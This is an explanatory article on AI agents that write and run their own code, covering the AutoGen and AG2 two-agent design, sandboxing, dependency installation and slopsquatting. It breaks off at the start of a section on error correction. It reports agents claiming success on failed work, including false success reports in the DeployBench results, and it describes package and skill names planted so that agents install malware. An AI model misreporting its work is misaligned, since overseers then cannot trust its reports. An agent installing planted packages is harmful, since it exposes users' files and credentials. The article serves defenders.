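# AI agents that write, run and debug their own code: the assistant and user-proxy design, and the risks of running code locally

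## What these agents are and where the design came from

In a code-running agent, a language model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which then answers the user or corrects the program. A language model has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, so on its own it can only produce more text. An agent combines the model with ordinary software that passes it messages, carries out the actions it proposes and eventually stops the work. AutoGen, an open-source library that researchers at Microsoft and several universities released in 2023, divides this work between two agents, one that writes the code and one that runs it, a design that many others have copied.

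In a worked example from AutoGen's documentation, run on April 12, 2024, a user asks how much the shares of Meta and Tesla have gained since the start of the year. The model, a version of GPT-4, replies with two short Python scripts. The first prints the date. The second is meant to download the share prices, but it relies on a variable that exists only in the first script, so Python stops with an error. The model receives the error text and rewrites the script. The new version also fails, because it requests prices under Facebook's old ticker symbol, FB, and the data service has none. A third version uses the symbol META and works, showing Meta up 50.11% and Tesla down 30.86%. The user then asks for a chart, and the model writes a script that runs on the first attempt and saves a picture and a table of prices to disk. Nobody edited any of the code. The first question, including the two failed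 attempts, cost 32 cents in model fees.

### The parts of a run

The model in this example could correct its script only because the software resent the earlier messages (the question, the code and the error) with every call. Programmers call this record the message history. Resending it accounts for much of the traffic. For the share-price question, the model received 8,224 tokens (pieces of words) and wrote 1,264.

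When a reply includes code to run, the model puts that code in a code block, usually labeled with the programming language. A component called the code executor extracts the code, runs it and returns the output.

A running program is called a process, and the operating system gives each process its own memory. This explains the first error above. AutoGen ran the two scripts as separate processes, so a variable in one did not exist in the other. By default, a process also has the permissions of the user who started it, so it can read, change or delete any file that the user can. It can usually reach the internet too. Running an agent's code as an ordinary program on one's own computer is called local execution, and this is how the share-price scripts ran.

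When a process ends, it returns a number called the exit code. The two failed scripts returned 1. Zero means the process ended without reporting an error, but its answer can still be wrong. Later in the same AutoGen session, the user asks for a blog post about the saved prices, which cover 69 trading days. The model writes a script that should contain all of them but copies only three, with an ellipsis in place of the rest. The script ends with exit code 0, and the model presents three-day averages as averages for the whole period. Its post gives Tesla's lowest closing price as $171.76, although the saved table has $162.50 for March 14.

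Most scripts also need libraries, which are code that other people have written and published. These libraries, and any libraries they need in turn, are the script's dependencies. The example used yfinance to fetch prices, and yfinance needs pandas, a library for handling tables.

A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and resources a program can reach. One common kind is the container, a group of processes with its own view of files and the network. A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the computer it runs on. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. Each container starts from an image, a stored set of files that can include Python and the libraries the program needs.

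### Why running code helps a model

The most obvious gain from running code is exact calculation. In *AutoGen*, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 5,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. It solved 55.18% of them alone and 69.48% with AutoGen's two standard agents and Python for the calculations. A rival system, in which several agents debated the answer without running any code, failed all three attempts to simplify a fraction with square roots because of calculation errors.

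Still, the 14 points may not all come from Python, since AutoGen also gave the model its own instructions and the chance to revise its work. Even when the interpreter runs code correctly, the answer can be wrong if the method is wrong. On a second problem, from number theory, ChatGPT with its own code interpreter was wrong in all three trials, and AutoGen was wrong in one, where the code itself produced the wrong answer. These results are also from a 2023 model, so they are a poor guide to how much a current one gains.

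Code also gives a model access to files and data outside its training data. The version of GPT-4 in the share-price example dates from June 2023, so it could not have learned 2024 prices in training, but a script could fetch them.

The third gain is feedback from outside the model. The model wrote FB because that was the symbol it had learned, and it might well have repeated the symbol if asked to check its own script. The empty reply from the data service gave it new information. Such feedback helps only if it reaches the model. Wu and colleagues also tested AutoGPT, an early agent program, on the square-root and number-theory problems. AutoGPT kept writing code without the command that prints the result, so it never received an answer and failed all six trials.

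### From AutoGen to its successors

Wu and colleagues described AutoGen in a paper in August 2023, and by AG2's account a first public preview followed in September. The library supplied two ready-made agents. The assistant agent (AssistantAgent) uses a language model to plan the task and write the program. The user proxy agent (UserProxyAgent) stands in for the user. It passes on what a person types or, if nobody types anything, runs the code in the assistant agent's message and reports the result. Wu and colleagues warned in the same paper that letting agents change things outside the conversation, for instance by installing packages, "could be risky", and they left the safeguards to developers.

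The project split a year later, in September 2024, when some of its creators parted ways with Microsoft and made their own copy of the code, according to Saplin in *Microsoft Autogen Has Split in 2... Wait 3... No, 4 Parts*. In November they set up a separate project, AG2, which Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu now administer. The two sides dispute which project is AutoGen's true successor. AG2 describes itself as the continuation of AutoGen under "the original AutoGen creators and contributors". Microsoft's team replied in *Clarification Regarding AutoGen Forks* that most of the people behind AutoGen from the start had stayed, and that nobody at Microsoft was involved in any of the copies. In a comment under Saplin's article, Gagan Bansal, the second author of the 2023 paper, objected to the phrase "original creators" and preferred "part of the Autogen team split off".

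For users, the quarrel matters mainly because of package names. AG2 kept the Python packages autogen and pyautogen. According to Microsoft's *Migration Guide for v0.2 to v0.4*, releases of pyautogen have not come from Microsoft since version 0.2.34. The share-price example of April 2024 includes an instruction to install pyautogen, so anyone who follows it today gets software from a different publisher than a reader would have then.

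Microsoft rewrote its own version of AutoGen from scratch and released it as AutoGen 0.4 in January 2025. It then combined AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, its other library for building agents, into Microsoft Agent Framework. A preview came out in October 2025, and Microsoft (2026) announced version 1.0 in early April 2026.

The original design is now in maintenance in both lines. When the Agent Framework preview appeared, Microsoft told VentureBeat that AutoGen would get no new features but would still receive bug fixes and security patches. But according to the current notice in Microsoft's *AutoGen* repository, the project will get no new features or enhancements and is "community managed going forward". Anyone still running model-written code through AutoGen therefore can't count on Microsoft to fix its security flaws.

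AG2 made a similar break. It released version 0.13 in May 2026 and a redesigned version 1.0 later that year, and the package has since reached version 1.3.4. The older code, including AssistantAgent and UserProxyAgent, continues as AG2 Classic, which receives only critical and security fixes, according to AG2's *Release History*. That page lists the Classic package as autogen, but the installation instructions on AG2's Python Package Index page use ag2-classic, so it helps to check which one a project has.

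### One agent with a tool

Newer frameworks mostly use one agent where AutoGen used two. They rely on tools, which are functions that the model can request by name. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result. In AutoGen 0.2, a developer needed one agent to request the tool and another to execute it, and had to start a new two-agent chat for every request from the user. In version 0.4, Microsoft says, "you really just need one agent". The user proxy agent in 0.4 no longer runs code and only collects input from a person. Developers who want to keep the old pattern can use a separate agent to run code blocks.

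Running code then becomes one tool among others. AG2's *Code Execution* describes a function called run_code. The model gives it a program and the name of the program's language, and it returns the output and the exit code. As in the share-price example, the model writes code, the code runs, and the result goes back to the model. How long this cycle continues depends on the framework. The assistant agent in AutoGen 0.4 stops after one round of tool use unless the developer raises the limit, while the agent in Agent Framework, according to Microsoft, keeps calling tools until it has a final answer.

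The software around the model is called the harness, and it makes up most of a modern coding agent. InfoQ's *Microsoft Agent Framework Harness and Hosted Agents Reach General Availability* reports an analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which classed about 98.4% of some 512,000 lines as harness code for permissions, sandboxing, passing requests to tools and recovering from errors. The analysis used leaked code that included machine-generated lines, so the figure isn't accurate to a tenth of a percent. It is also less telling than the fact that several teams, including those behind OpenAI's Codex CLI and Aider, independently arrived at much the same structure.

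With no second agent to end the conversation, the harness needs a way to stop it. InfoQ describes a test by a Microsoft architect in which Agent Framework halted a runaway loop after 40 rounds, while GitHub's Copilot SDK, with its external stopping controls switched off, ran to 300 rounds without stopping by itself.

Code can also replace a long series of separate tool requests. In a method Microsoft calls CodeAct, the model writes one short program that calls all the tools it needs. Microsoft (2026) timed a job that added up order totals for many users. It took 27.81 seconds with separate requests and 13.23 seconds with CodeAct, which also used 64% fewer tokens. These figures come from the company's own test of a single workload, chosen to involve dozens of small calls. Each program runs in a new microVM, a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel.

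### Speed, isolation and reproducibility

A developer using AG2 can change where code runs without changing the run_code tool. The program can run in a Docker container on the same computer, on a paid service such as Daytona, or on a machine of the developer's own.

Where the code runs affects speed, mainly through startup time. AG2 creates a container at the first call and reuses it, so only the first call has to wait for startup. Using a fresh microVM for every call adds a startup delay each time, though each delay may be very short.

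Isolation is the degree to which the place where code runs keeps a program away from the user's files, passwords, network and other programs. Local execution provides almost none. An early sample program in AutoGen's introduction had Docker switched off, next to a comment recommending that users switch it on. AG2's Docker setting isolates programs much more. By default, it cuts off the network and limits memory to 512 megabytes. The share-price script would fail there because it has to download its data, and the user would have to restore network access to get an answer.

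Reproducibility means that the same code gives the same result on another computer or at a later date. The successful share-price script ran with a warning that a future version of pandas would change how it interprets the expression used to pick out the last price. The same script would break with that version. A container image can keep the library versions the same, but the share prices can still change. A container reused between calls also accumulates files and packages from earlier runs, so a script may work in it and fail in a new one.

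## Setting up the two agents and following one task through

AG2 Classic still includes the original pair of agents, and a short Python program can set them up. The assistant agent needs the name of a language model and a key for the provider's paid service. The user proxy agent needs a folder to work in, a time limit, and a choice between Docker and local execution. According to AG2's *UserProxyAgent*, the user proxy agent by default has no language model, runs code in Docker, and asks a person for input every time a message arrives. The conversation starts when the developer gives the user proxy agent a first message with the task.

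### How the messages travel

Each agent replies automatically to any message it receives, and its reply triggers the other agent's, so no central program decides whose turn it is. Wu and colleagues chose this arrangement so that a developer only has to define how each agent replies, which then determines the order of events.

Both agents go through the same steps to produce a reply. In outline, AG2's *conversable agent* gives them as follows:

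1. The agent checks whether the conversation should end and, if its settings require it, asks a person for input.
2. It runs any tools that the message requests.
3. It runs any code that the message contains.
4. It asks its language model for a reply.

Each agent stops at the first step that yields a reply. The assistant agent has code execution switched off, so it reaches step 4 when it receives an ordinary message. The user proxy agent has no model. It replies with whatever a person types, and if nobody types anything, it looks for code.

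The user proxy agent looks through the messages that have arrived since it last spoke and runs the code blocks in the most recent one that contains any. It runs the blocks in order and stops if one fails. If a block has no language label, the software guesses the language. The user proxy agent then sends the assistant agent a single message with the exit code and "execution succeeded" or "execution failed", followed by the output. The assistant agent's model receives this message as though a user had typed it.

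Sometimes the assistant's reply contains no code to run. In an example from Microsoft's *Jupyter Code Executor*, GPT-4 responded to a question about Fibonacci numbers with a plan to define a function, but no code. The user proxy agent sent its default reply, an empty message, and GPT-4's next message contained the code.

### Stopping the conversation and asking a person

Two agents that always reply would never finish. The assistant agent is usually instructed to write the word TERMINATE when everything is done. This has no effect unless the other agent checks for the word, and AG2's *Ending a chat* advises developers to put the test on the agent that receives the message. The test also has to match what models write. In an early version of Microsoft's AutoGen, the default test accepted only a message containing nothing but TERMINATE. The conversation would not have ended if the model had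 put a closing paragraph before the word, as models often do.

If the signal to stop doesn't end a conversation, a cap on consecutive automatic replies will. The default cap in AG2 Classic is 100, which allows up to 100 unsupervised runs of model-written code. Most tasks need far fewer, and the share-price question took three attempts. Developers can also limit the number of turns, where one turn is a message from each agent.

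A setting called human_input_mode determines when a person gets a say. AG2 describes three values:

- NEVER: the agent never asks. The conversation ends by itself at the stop word or the cap.
- TERMINATE: the agent asks only when it reaches the stop word or the cap. If the person types a reply, the conversation continues and the count starts again from zero.
- ALWAYS: the agent asks before every reply and ignores the cap.

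AG2 demonstrates TERMINATE with a number-guessing game that caps consecutive automatic replies at one, so a person gets a turn after every automatic reply. With a somewhat higher cap, the person would get a turn every few replies.

With ALWAYS, pressing Enter on an empty line runs the code, and typing "exit" ends the conversation. Any other text, even "yes, go ahead", goes to the assistant agent in place of a result, and the code does not run. Because the quickest response runs the code, people may run it without reading it first.

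Typed text can also help with the task itself. Wu and colleagues gave hints on a geometry problem that no system in their comparison had solved in three attempts, and they report that AutoGen can use such hints to solve problems it can't solve alone. They advise developers to start every new application with ALWAYS, even one meant to run unattended later, so that developers can see the mistakes and adjust the instructions.

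A separate time limit applies to each run of code. AG2's example sets it to ten seconds, and the local executor in Microsoft's later versions of AutoGen allows 60 seconds for each block by default. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors.local* shows that when a block takes longer, the executor ends the process, skips any remaining blocks and returns exit code 124 with the word "Timeout". It discards whatever the slow block had printed, so the model receives the timeout message but no record of how far the program got.

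### The assistant agent's instructions

A model's input must include the fact that a program will run its code, because the model has no other source for this information. Developers include it in a system message, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the conversation at every call. The assistant agent comes with a system message, which AG2 prints in full. The message contains almost no reasons for its rules, but most of them follow from how the code executor works.

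| Instruction | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Use code to collect information, such as a web page, a file or the date | The model has no other access to these things |
| Label each block with its language | The executor uses the label to choose between Python and the shell |
| Write complete scripts | The user proxy agent runs the text as it is and can't fill in gaps |
| Use code blocks only for code that should run | The executor would run an illustration too |
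| Print the results | The executor returns only what the program prints |
| Send one code block per reply | Each block runs in its own process, so a second block can't use the first one's variables |
| After an error, fix it and send the full script again | A few corrected lines would not run by themselves in a new process |
| Verify the answer and give evidence | Exit code 0 doesn't mean that the answer is right |
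| Write TERMINATE at the end | The user proxy agent can test for the word |

If corrections don't help, the model is also instructed to go back over its assumptions, collect more information and try a different approach.

Verification is the vaguest of these requests, and a small example shows why it matters. AG2 and Microsoft both asked a model for the 14th Fibonacci number. AG2's script printed 233, while the script in Microsoft's *Command Line Code Executor* printed 377. Both ended with exit code 0. The 14th number is 233 if the sequence starts with 0 and 377 if it starts with 1. Microsoft's model described 0 and 1 as the first two numbers, which makes 233 the 14th, but then reported 377 as a success. Its shorter instructions left out the request to verify. AG2's model had that request and wrote out the sequence up to 233, which fits its own definition. Neither model mentioned that the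 question has two reasonable answers.

### The stock-chart task

AG2's documentation also has a full transcript of a longer task. On February 28, 2024, a user asked for a chart of how much Tesla and Meta shares had gained since the start of the year. Both agents were built from AG2's general agent class and had the usual two roles. The user proxy agent's human input mode was set to ALWAYS, and it ran code locally with the ten-second limit. The settings on the page now list gpt-5-nano, which is newer than the transcript, so an older model must have written the code.

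The user proxy agent sends the first message, which contains the request, the date and a name for the picture file. Since the message includes the date, the model doesn't need a script to find it.

The assistant agent replies with a plan and two code blocks. The plan is to fetch the prices with the pandas_datareader library, but the code uses yfinance instead. The first block is a shell command that installs yfinance, pandas and the charting library matplotlib. The second is a Python script whose first line gives the filename the executor should use to save it. The script downloads the prices, calculates the gains, draws a line for each company, saves the chart and prints a message confirming the save. Below the script are instructions for the user to save the code and run it with Python. The user proxy agent ignores them because it processes only code blocks.

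The user proxy agent then prompts the person for input. The person presses Enter, and the executor runs the installation command and then the script.

The third message contains exit code 0 and the combined output of both blocks. Three lines show that the libraries were already on the computer, and the script's confirmation follows. The agent therefore had nothing to install, although according to AG2's commentary it installed the packages.

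In the fourth message, the assistant agent reports success, describes the chart and writes TERMINATE. The model had not seen the chart, because the executor returned only text. The model's only evidence that the chart existed was a sentence it had written into the script. It asked the user to check the chart, which was good advice because the script adds up daily percentage changes instead of compounding them and so plots the wrong gains.

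The model's first reply also broke the instruction "Don't include multiple code blocks in one response" by including two. The executor ran both because the software doesn't count them. This did no harm here and saved a round of messages. In the share-price session of April 2024, GPT-4 also sent two blocks at once, but the second failed because it needed a variable from the first.

Instructions in prose make a behavior more likely, but they can't guarantee it. Wu and colleagues write that models "do not follow all the instructions perfectly", so the rest of the system has to handle the exceptions. They found that GPT-4 followed the instructions better than GPT-3.5-turbo did. A still better model would presumably break fewer rules, but a developer who needs a rule to hold every time has to write it into the software. The time limit is such a rule, and it ends a slow program whatever the model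 has written. A model told in the system message not to delete files could still write code that deletes them.

### A new process for each block, or one lasting session

The stock-chart task used a command-line executor, which saves each block to a file and runs the file in a new process. Later blocks can use files that earlier blocks saved, but not their variables. The alternative is an executor based on Jupyter, the software behind interactive notebooks, which keeps one Python process, called a kernel, running between blocks. A table of prices loaded by one block is still in memory for the next. Microsoft notes that only the failing code has to run again after an error, which can save time if an earlier block spent minutes downloading data.

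The two executors need opposite instructions, and Microsoft calls it critical to change the system message along with the executor. For Jupyter, Microsoft tells the model to write code in small steps, avoid repeating itself, and put imports, function definitions, slow operations and code that produces output in separate blocks. A model that followed this advice with a command-line executor would repeatedly hit the missing-variable error from the share-price session. A model that kept the standard instructions under Jupyter would still finish its work, but it would resend and rerun whole scripts for no benefit.

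In a lasting session, a block may work only because an earlier block, perhaps one the model has since corrected, left a variable behind. The final script can then fail, or give a different result, when someone runs it by itself. With the command-line executor, a script that runs successfully doesn't depend on leftover variables, although it may still depend on leftover files.

The run_code tool in AG2's newer design still starts a new process for every piece of code, even inside a container that stays open. AG2 tells developers to save to disk anything that a later call will need.

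Microsoft's Jupyter executor runs code on the server it connects to, which can be on the user's own computer, in Docker or on another machine.

### The mathematics test

Wu and colleagues tested the two standard agents in two stages on MATH, a set of competition problems. They used GPT-4 throughout and installed sympy, a Python library for algebra, in advance so that the test did not depend on the model's ability to install anything.

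The first stage had 120 problems of the highest difficulty, 20 from each of six subject areas, with geometry left out. AutoGen solved the most, ahead of GPT-4 alone and two paid versions of ChatGPT, one with a code interpreter and one with the Wolfram Alpha calculation engine. With so few problems, chance can shift a score by up to about nine percentage points in either direction, so small gaps between systems mean little. An agent from LangChain, another library for building agents, could run Python but still did worse than GPT-4 without any tools.

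The second stage used the full test set of 5,000 problems. AutoGen answered 69.48% of them correctly, or 3,474, which is 715 more than GPT-4 alone. Chance can't explain a gap of that size. But AutoGen was compared only with GPT-4 alone at this stage. The researchers left out ChatGPT because someone would have had to enter the problems by hand under an hourly message limit, and they dropped the systems that had done worse than GPT-4 in the first stage.

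A 2023 result suggests that the gain came from running code rather than from having two agents. The Decoder's *GPT-4 Code Interpreter smashes maths benchmarks, hits new SOTA* reports that GPT-4 with its built-in code interpreter, and no second agent, scored 69.7% on MATH. That is almost the same as AutoGen's score, although the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4. The score rose to 84.3% when researchers had the model check its answers with code and then gave the checked answers more weight in a vote among several attempts. Some of that increase comes from the voting, but the result still suggests that verification deserves more than one sentence in the system message.

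By late 2026, models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so school competition problems are no longer a good test of how much a code executor helps.

### Does the split make running code safer?

Dividing the work between two agents has two practical advantages. The code has to arrive as a message before it runs, so a person can be asked to approve it first. And since only one agent runs code, a developer can change the executor in one place. AG2 Classic offers command-line and Jupyter executors, which can each run locally or in Docker, and connections to three outside services. A single agent with a code tool can have both advantages if its harness pauses for approval before running the tool and lets the developer choose where the code runs.

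Splitting the work between two agents doesn't by itself protect the computer. Both agents are objects in the same Python program, which runs under one user account. The user proxy agent has no model to judge the code. If a developer sets its human input mode to NEVER and chooses local execution, it passes each code block to the operating system as the block arrives.

The working folder offers little protection either. Microsoft's later local executor does not save scripts outside that folder, but a running script can open any file that the user can. Every program the executor runs also gets a copy of the executor's environment variables, named settings that often include passwords and keys. AG2's example program reads its OpenAI key from an environment variable, and a script written by the model could read such a key too if it ran in Microsoft's executor.

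Local execution has one partial safeguard. AG2's *local commandline code executor* includes a function that checks code for dangerous commands, for users who don't have Docker or prefer not to use it. Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors.local* describes a similar filter for the later executor, based on a list of dangerous commands. But that executor's published source code contains no such check, so it runs the model's code unfiltered.

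## Letting the agent install the libraries it needs

In the stock-chart task, the computer already had the libraries the model's code needed. In a new container, pip (Python's standard installer) would have had to download them and their dependencies from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry.

### How an agent chooses what to install

For a new script, the model usually lists the libraries from memory, as it did here. The list has to match the code rather than the plan, since the two can differ, as they did in that task.

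An existing software project gives the agent more information, because its developers have usually written down what the project needs in the README (the project's introductory text), in configuration files, and in the scripts that automatically test each new version. In *EnvPilot*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a setup agent that reads these files before it runs anything. It notes the language version, the installer and the build commands, then searches a store of 667 fixes from earlier projects for likely problems. They argue that an agent wastes attempts if it looks things up only after a failure.

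Project files can also be wrong. In *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 323 projects after putting deliberate errors into their READMEs. One README listed Python 3.6 as sufficient for a project that needs 3.8. The agents could often find the faulty step but had trouble fixing it.

If a library is still missing when the script runs, Python stops with a ModuleNotFoundError, and the agent can install the library and try again. But the same error can come from a missing system library, which needs a different fix (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *SETUPX*). The name in the error may also differ from the name of the package. For example, a script that imports cv2 needs the package opencv-python (Raj and Sahu, 2026, *Names Can Hurt*). If the agent runs "pip install cv2" instead, pip looks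 for whatever package someone has registered as cv2.

### Preparing libraries in advance or installing them on demand

A developer can avoid much of this by installing the libraries before the agent starts. GitHub allows this for its Copilot agent, which works in a temporary environment. Copilot can find the dependencies by trial and error, but according to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*, this "can be slow and unreliable", and the agent may have no access to private packages. Once the libraries are installed, the developer can also cut off the network during the run. The setup still needs checking, because if one step fails, Copilot skips the remaining steps and starts work anyway.

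Knowing which libraries to prepare is the harder problem. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which packages agents imported at each turn in 6,833 sessions, taken from agent benchmarks, data science tasks and debugging. In 30.8% of the sessions, the agent imported new packages after the first turn, and on average it kept adding them until turn 3.7. An agent chooses each step after seeing the output of the last one, so the full list of packages doesn't exist when the session begins. In one session, the agent first classified product reviews as positive or negative, then grouped them by topic and drew interactive charts. The later steps needed four libraries that the first had not used.

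The 30.8% figure is based on imports, so it overstates how often an agent would have to install something, because a well-stocked image would already contain many of these packages. Most of the scripts that Sivaraman and colleagues analyzed shared a core of NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn, three standard libraries for data work. But a group of 11,664 scripts used 2,472 different combinations of packages, and three quarters of those combinations occurred only once. One large image can cover nearly all of these combinations, though it takes longer to start.

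Installing libraries on demand also covers the rare cases. But it makes the agent wait for downloads, requires an open network connection, and lets the model choose which packages to install.

A fixed list of allowed packages is a compromise. The agent can still add libraries during a session, but the installer blocks any that a person hasn't approved. A task that needs an unlisted library stops until someone adds it to the list. That should rarely happen with a monthly sales report, but it could happen several times a day in open-ended research, and people who approve packages that often may stop checking them closely.

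### How well agents set up real projects

Setting up an unfamiliar project is harder than installing three libraries for a chart. Besides EnvPilot and SetupX, two benchmarks measure this. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had agents build Docker images for ordinary open-source projects. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a published research paper, its code and an almost empty virtual machine, and did not allow Docker.

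| Study | Tasks | What counted as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 334 tasks from 40 projects in nine languages | In the agent's image, the agent's own test fails on the faulty code and passes on the corrected code | 37.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | 112 projects in nine languages | A language model judges whether the project's tests ran properly | 75.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 100 Python projects | One agent looks for setup faults, and a second agent confirms none of them | 92% |
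| Wang and colleagues | 51 tasks from research papers | A hidden program runs a small version of the paper's experiment and checks the output | 51.0% |

These scores can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and measures differ too much. The two highest come from tools that the researchers built themselves, with language models judging the results. Wang and colleagues' 51.0% is easier to trust because they used fixed checks and an existing agent program. GPT-5.3-Codex achieved that score, while GPT-5.4-Mini scored 7.8%. For 32 of the 51 tasks, at least one of the five models succeeded, and the researchers' own setup scripts solved all 51. None of the four studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so current agents probably do better.

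The software around the model also makes a large difference. Zhou and colleagues ran eight systems on the same model, Alibaba's qwen3.5-plus. Claude Code scored 73% and SetupX scored 92%. SetupX searches a store of fixes from other projects and can return the container to an earlier state when an installation goes wrong. Without the store, it scored 82%. Running SetupX on Claude Opus 4.6 instead left its score at 92% and raised the cost more than tenfold.

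Most failures happen at the build stage. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, 36% of attempts ended with a Docker image that would not build, and fewer than 3% failed because a library was missing from an image that did build. Projects in Go, which has a uniform way of declaring dependencies, succeeded most often, at 54.5%. C, C++, Java and Rust projects succeeded less often because they often depend on particular compilers and system libraries. In DeployBench, the recurring causes of failure were incompatible package versions, missing graphics-card software, failed compilation, misplaced data files and trouble with virtual machines. The tasks that all five models failed usually combined three or more of these problems.

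### Why an installation without errors can still be wrong

In 102 of the 181 failed runs in DeployBench, the agent stopped on its own before running out of time or steps. In 60 of these, the agent wrote in its report that it had succeeded.

In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex had to set up the code for AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks. It installed the paper's own library and wrote a small test that used only that library. The test passed and the agent reported success. When the hidden program ran the paper's training script, the script stopped at once because another library, huggingface_hub, was missing.

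An installer's exit code shows only that the installer finished. Zhou and colleagues compared the success signals of three setup tools, such as an image that built or an installation command that returned 0, with the results from their two checking agents. The tools' success rates were 23 to 52 percentage points higher than the agents' checks found. The gap was widest where 90% of projects passed a check that looked for missing imports without running the code, but only 38% passed when an agent tried to import the libraries.

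Pip can also install the wrong package without reporting an error. A model asked for a Python library that extracts tables from PDF files may suggest "pip install tabula" when the right package is tabula-py. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, found that tabula formats plain-text tables and has had no release since November 2012.

The most reliable way to check an installation is to run the real job on a small scale. For AdaLoRA, Wang and colleagues ran the paper's training script on 64 examples for three steps, which takes a few minutes and uses every part of the software that the full experiment needs.

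### What the install step can do to the computer

A Python installation normally holds one version of each package. If an agent installs a newer pandas for its own script, any other program that shares that installation gets the new version too and may break. A virtual environment, a separate folder of packages for one project, prevents this.

Conflicts can also build up inside a single project. Zhou and colleagues describe how Repo2Run, an earlier setup tool, failed on a smart-home project called FHEMPY. The project used Poetry, an installer that follows a recorded list of exact versions. When Poetry reported a conflict, Repo2Run repeatedly tried similar commands and then switched to pip, which installed different versions and caused further errors. A failed installation can leave behind conflicts that a simple undo command doesn't remove.

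Python and JavaScript packages can also execute arbitrary code during installation, before any script imports them (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024, *We Have a Package for You!*). Under local execution, this code has the user's permissions, and a virtual environment doesn't restrict it. In the stock-chart task, the person approved both the installation and the script by pressing Enter once. Even a careful reading of the script would not have shown them the code inside the packages.

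Upwind's *npm Malware Built for CI/CD and Cloud Compromise* describes a 2026 malware campaign on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The malware ran during installation, checked whether it had reached a valuable developer's computer or build server, and collected passwords and keys. It then tried to spread by using stolen credentials to publish more packages. The suspect releases included new versions of existing packages such as timeago.js, so an agent could have chosen the right package name and still installed the malware. A list of exact package versions, drawn up before the attack, would have kept these releases out.

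### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If nobody has registered the name, pip returns an error and the agent loses a little time. If an attacker has registered it, the agent may install malware. In this attack, called slopsquatting, the attacker asks a model many programming questions, collects the package names it invents, and publishes malware under them. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first uploads.

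Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked the packages against the registries. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The best commercial model of 2024 already had a rate of 3.6%, so the best models improved little in two years. DeepSeek, the one open model, did about as well as the others. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, up to 6.1%, partly because they counted correct import names as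 invented packages.

Small open models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7% of their Python packages on average, and 11.5% when they could look packages up first. The rate also depends on the type of request. For models that run on one's own computer, Raj and Sahu found rates of 0 to 10% on routine tasks and 40 to 73% on questions written to provoke invented names.

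Attackers have so far registered few of these names. Of 2,282 names invented by the models Churilov tested, 25 had been registered about six months later. One of the 25 had carried malware, which npm removed. Some of the other owners may be researchers who wanted to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found malware, which is more worrying. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

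### Agents that installed planted packages

Researchers have repeatedly shown that people or agents install packages whose names were invented by a model. In early 2024 Bar Lanyado published a harmless package as huggingface-cli, a name that models kept suggesting. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Download counts include automatic copying and security scans, so the number of people affected was probably much smaller.

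A case from January 2026 involved agents more directly. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the invented package name react-codeshift to a batch of model-written "skills", files of instructions that agents load for particular tasks. People copied the files, and by that month 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to run the nonexistent package. Eriksen registered the name with an empty package. After the usual burst of scanning on the first day, the package was still downloaded one to four times a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions.

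Skill names have the same weakness. In an experiment in *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), Claude Code recommended a skill that didn't exist. The researchers then published a harmless skill under that name, and Claude Code found and installed it when they told it to.

In August 2026, researchers found unclaimed package names in llms.txt files, which websites publish as guides for AI agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that such names appeared on 120 web domains. The researchers registered names from these files, and agents inside corporate networks installed the packages. One agent at a Fortune 500 company contacted the researchers' server in under an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). An agent that read the documentation would have been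 more exposed than one that relied on memory.

Criminals have taken a different approach in a campaign called PromptMink, which began in September 2025. 張 (2026), in *幽靈依賴* ("ghost dependencies"), attributes it to Famous Chollima, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The attackers publish packages that work as promised and write the documentation so that models will recommend them. The malware is in separate packages that these list as dependencies. The early targets were developers of cryptocurrency software.

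The usual advice is to check that a package exists before installing it. This catches unregistered names, which pip would reject anyway. Schipper looked up four names that a recent paper gave as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. Raj and Sahu therefore add a second test, a program that judges a package by its name and registry details. With both tests, 76% of runs on their 300 questions produced code free of invented packages. A list of approved packages is stricter, but to guard against an attack like PromptMink it has to cover every dependency as well as the packages the agent requests.

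## Correcting errors by running the code again

When a script fails because a library is missing or the code is faulty, the agent usually starts a repair round, in which the model reads the error, rewrites the code and has it run again. The share-price question of April 2024 took two rounds. In experiments since 2023, the first one or two rounds have brought most of the benefit, and starting afresh has sometimes worked better than repairing. If a program runs normally but gives a wrong result, the problem is harder to deal with because no error message starts a repair.

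### What the model sees after a failure

When Python stops a program because of an error, it prints a traceback, which the user proxy agent passes on to the model. The traceback lists the function calls that led to the error, with a file and line number for each, and ends with the type of error and a short description.

Some messages help much more than others.

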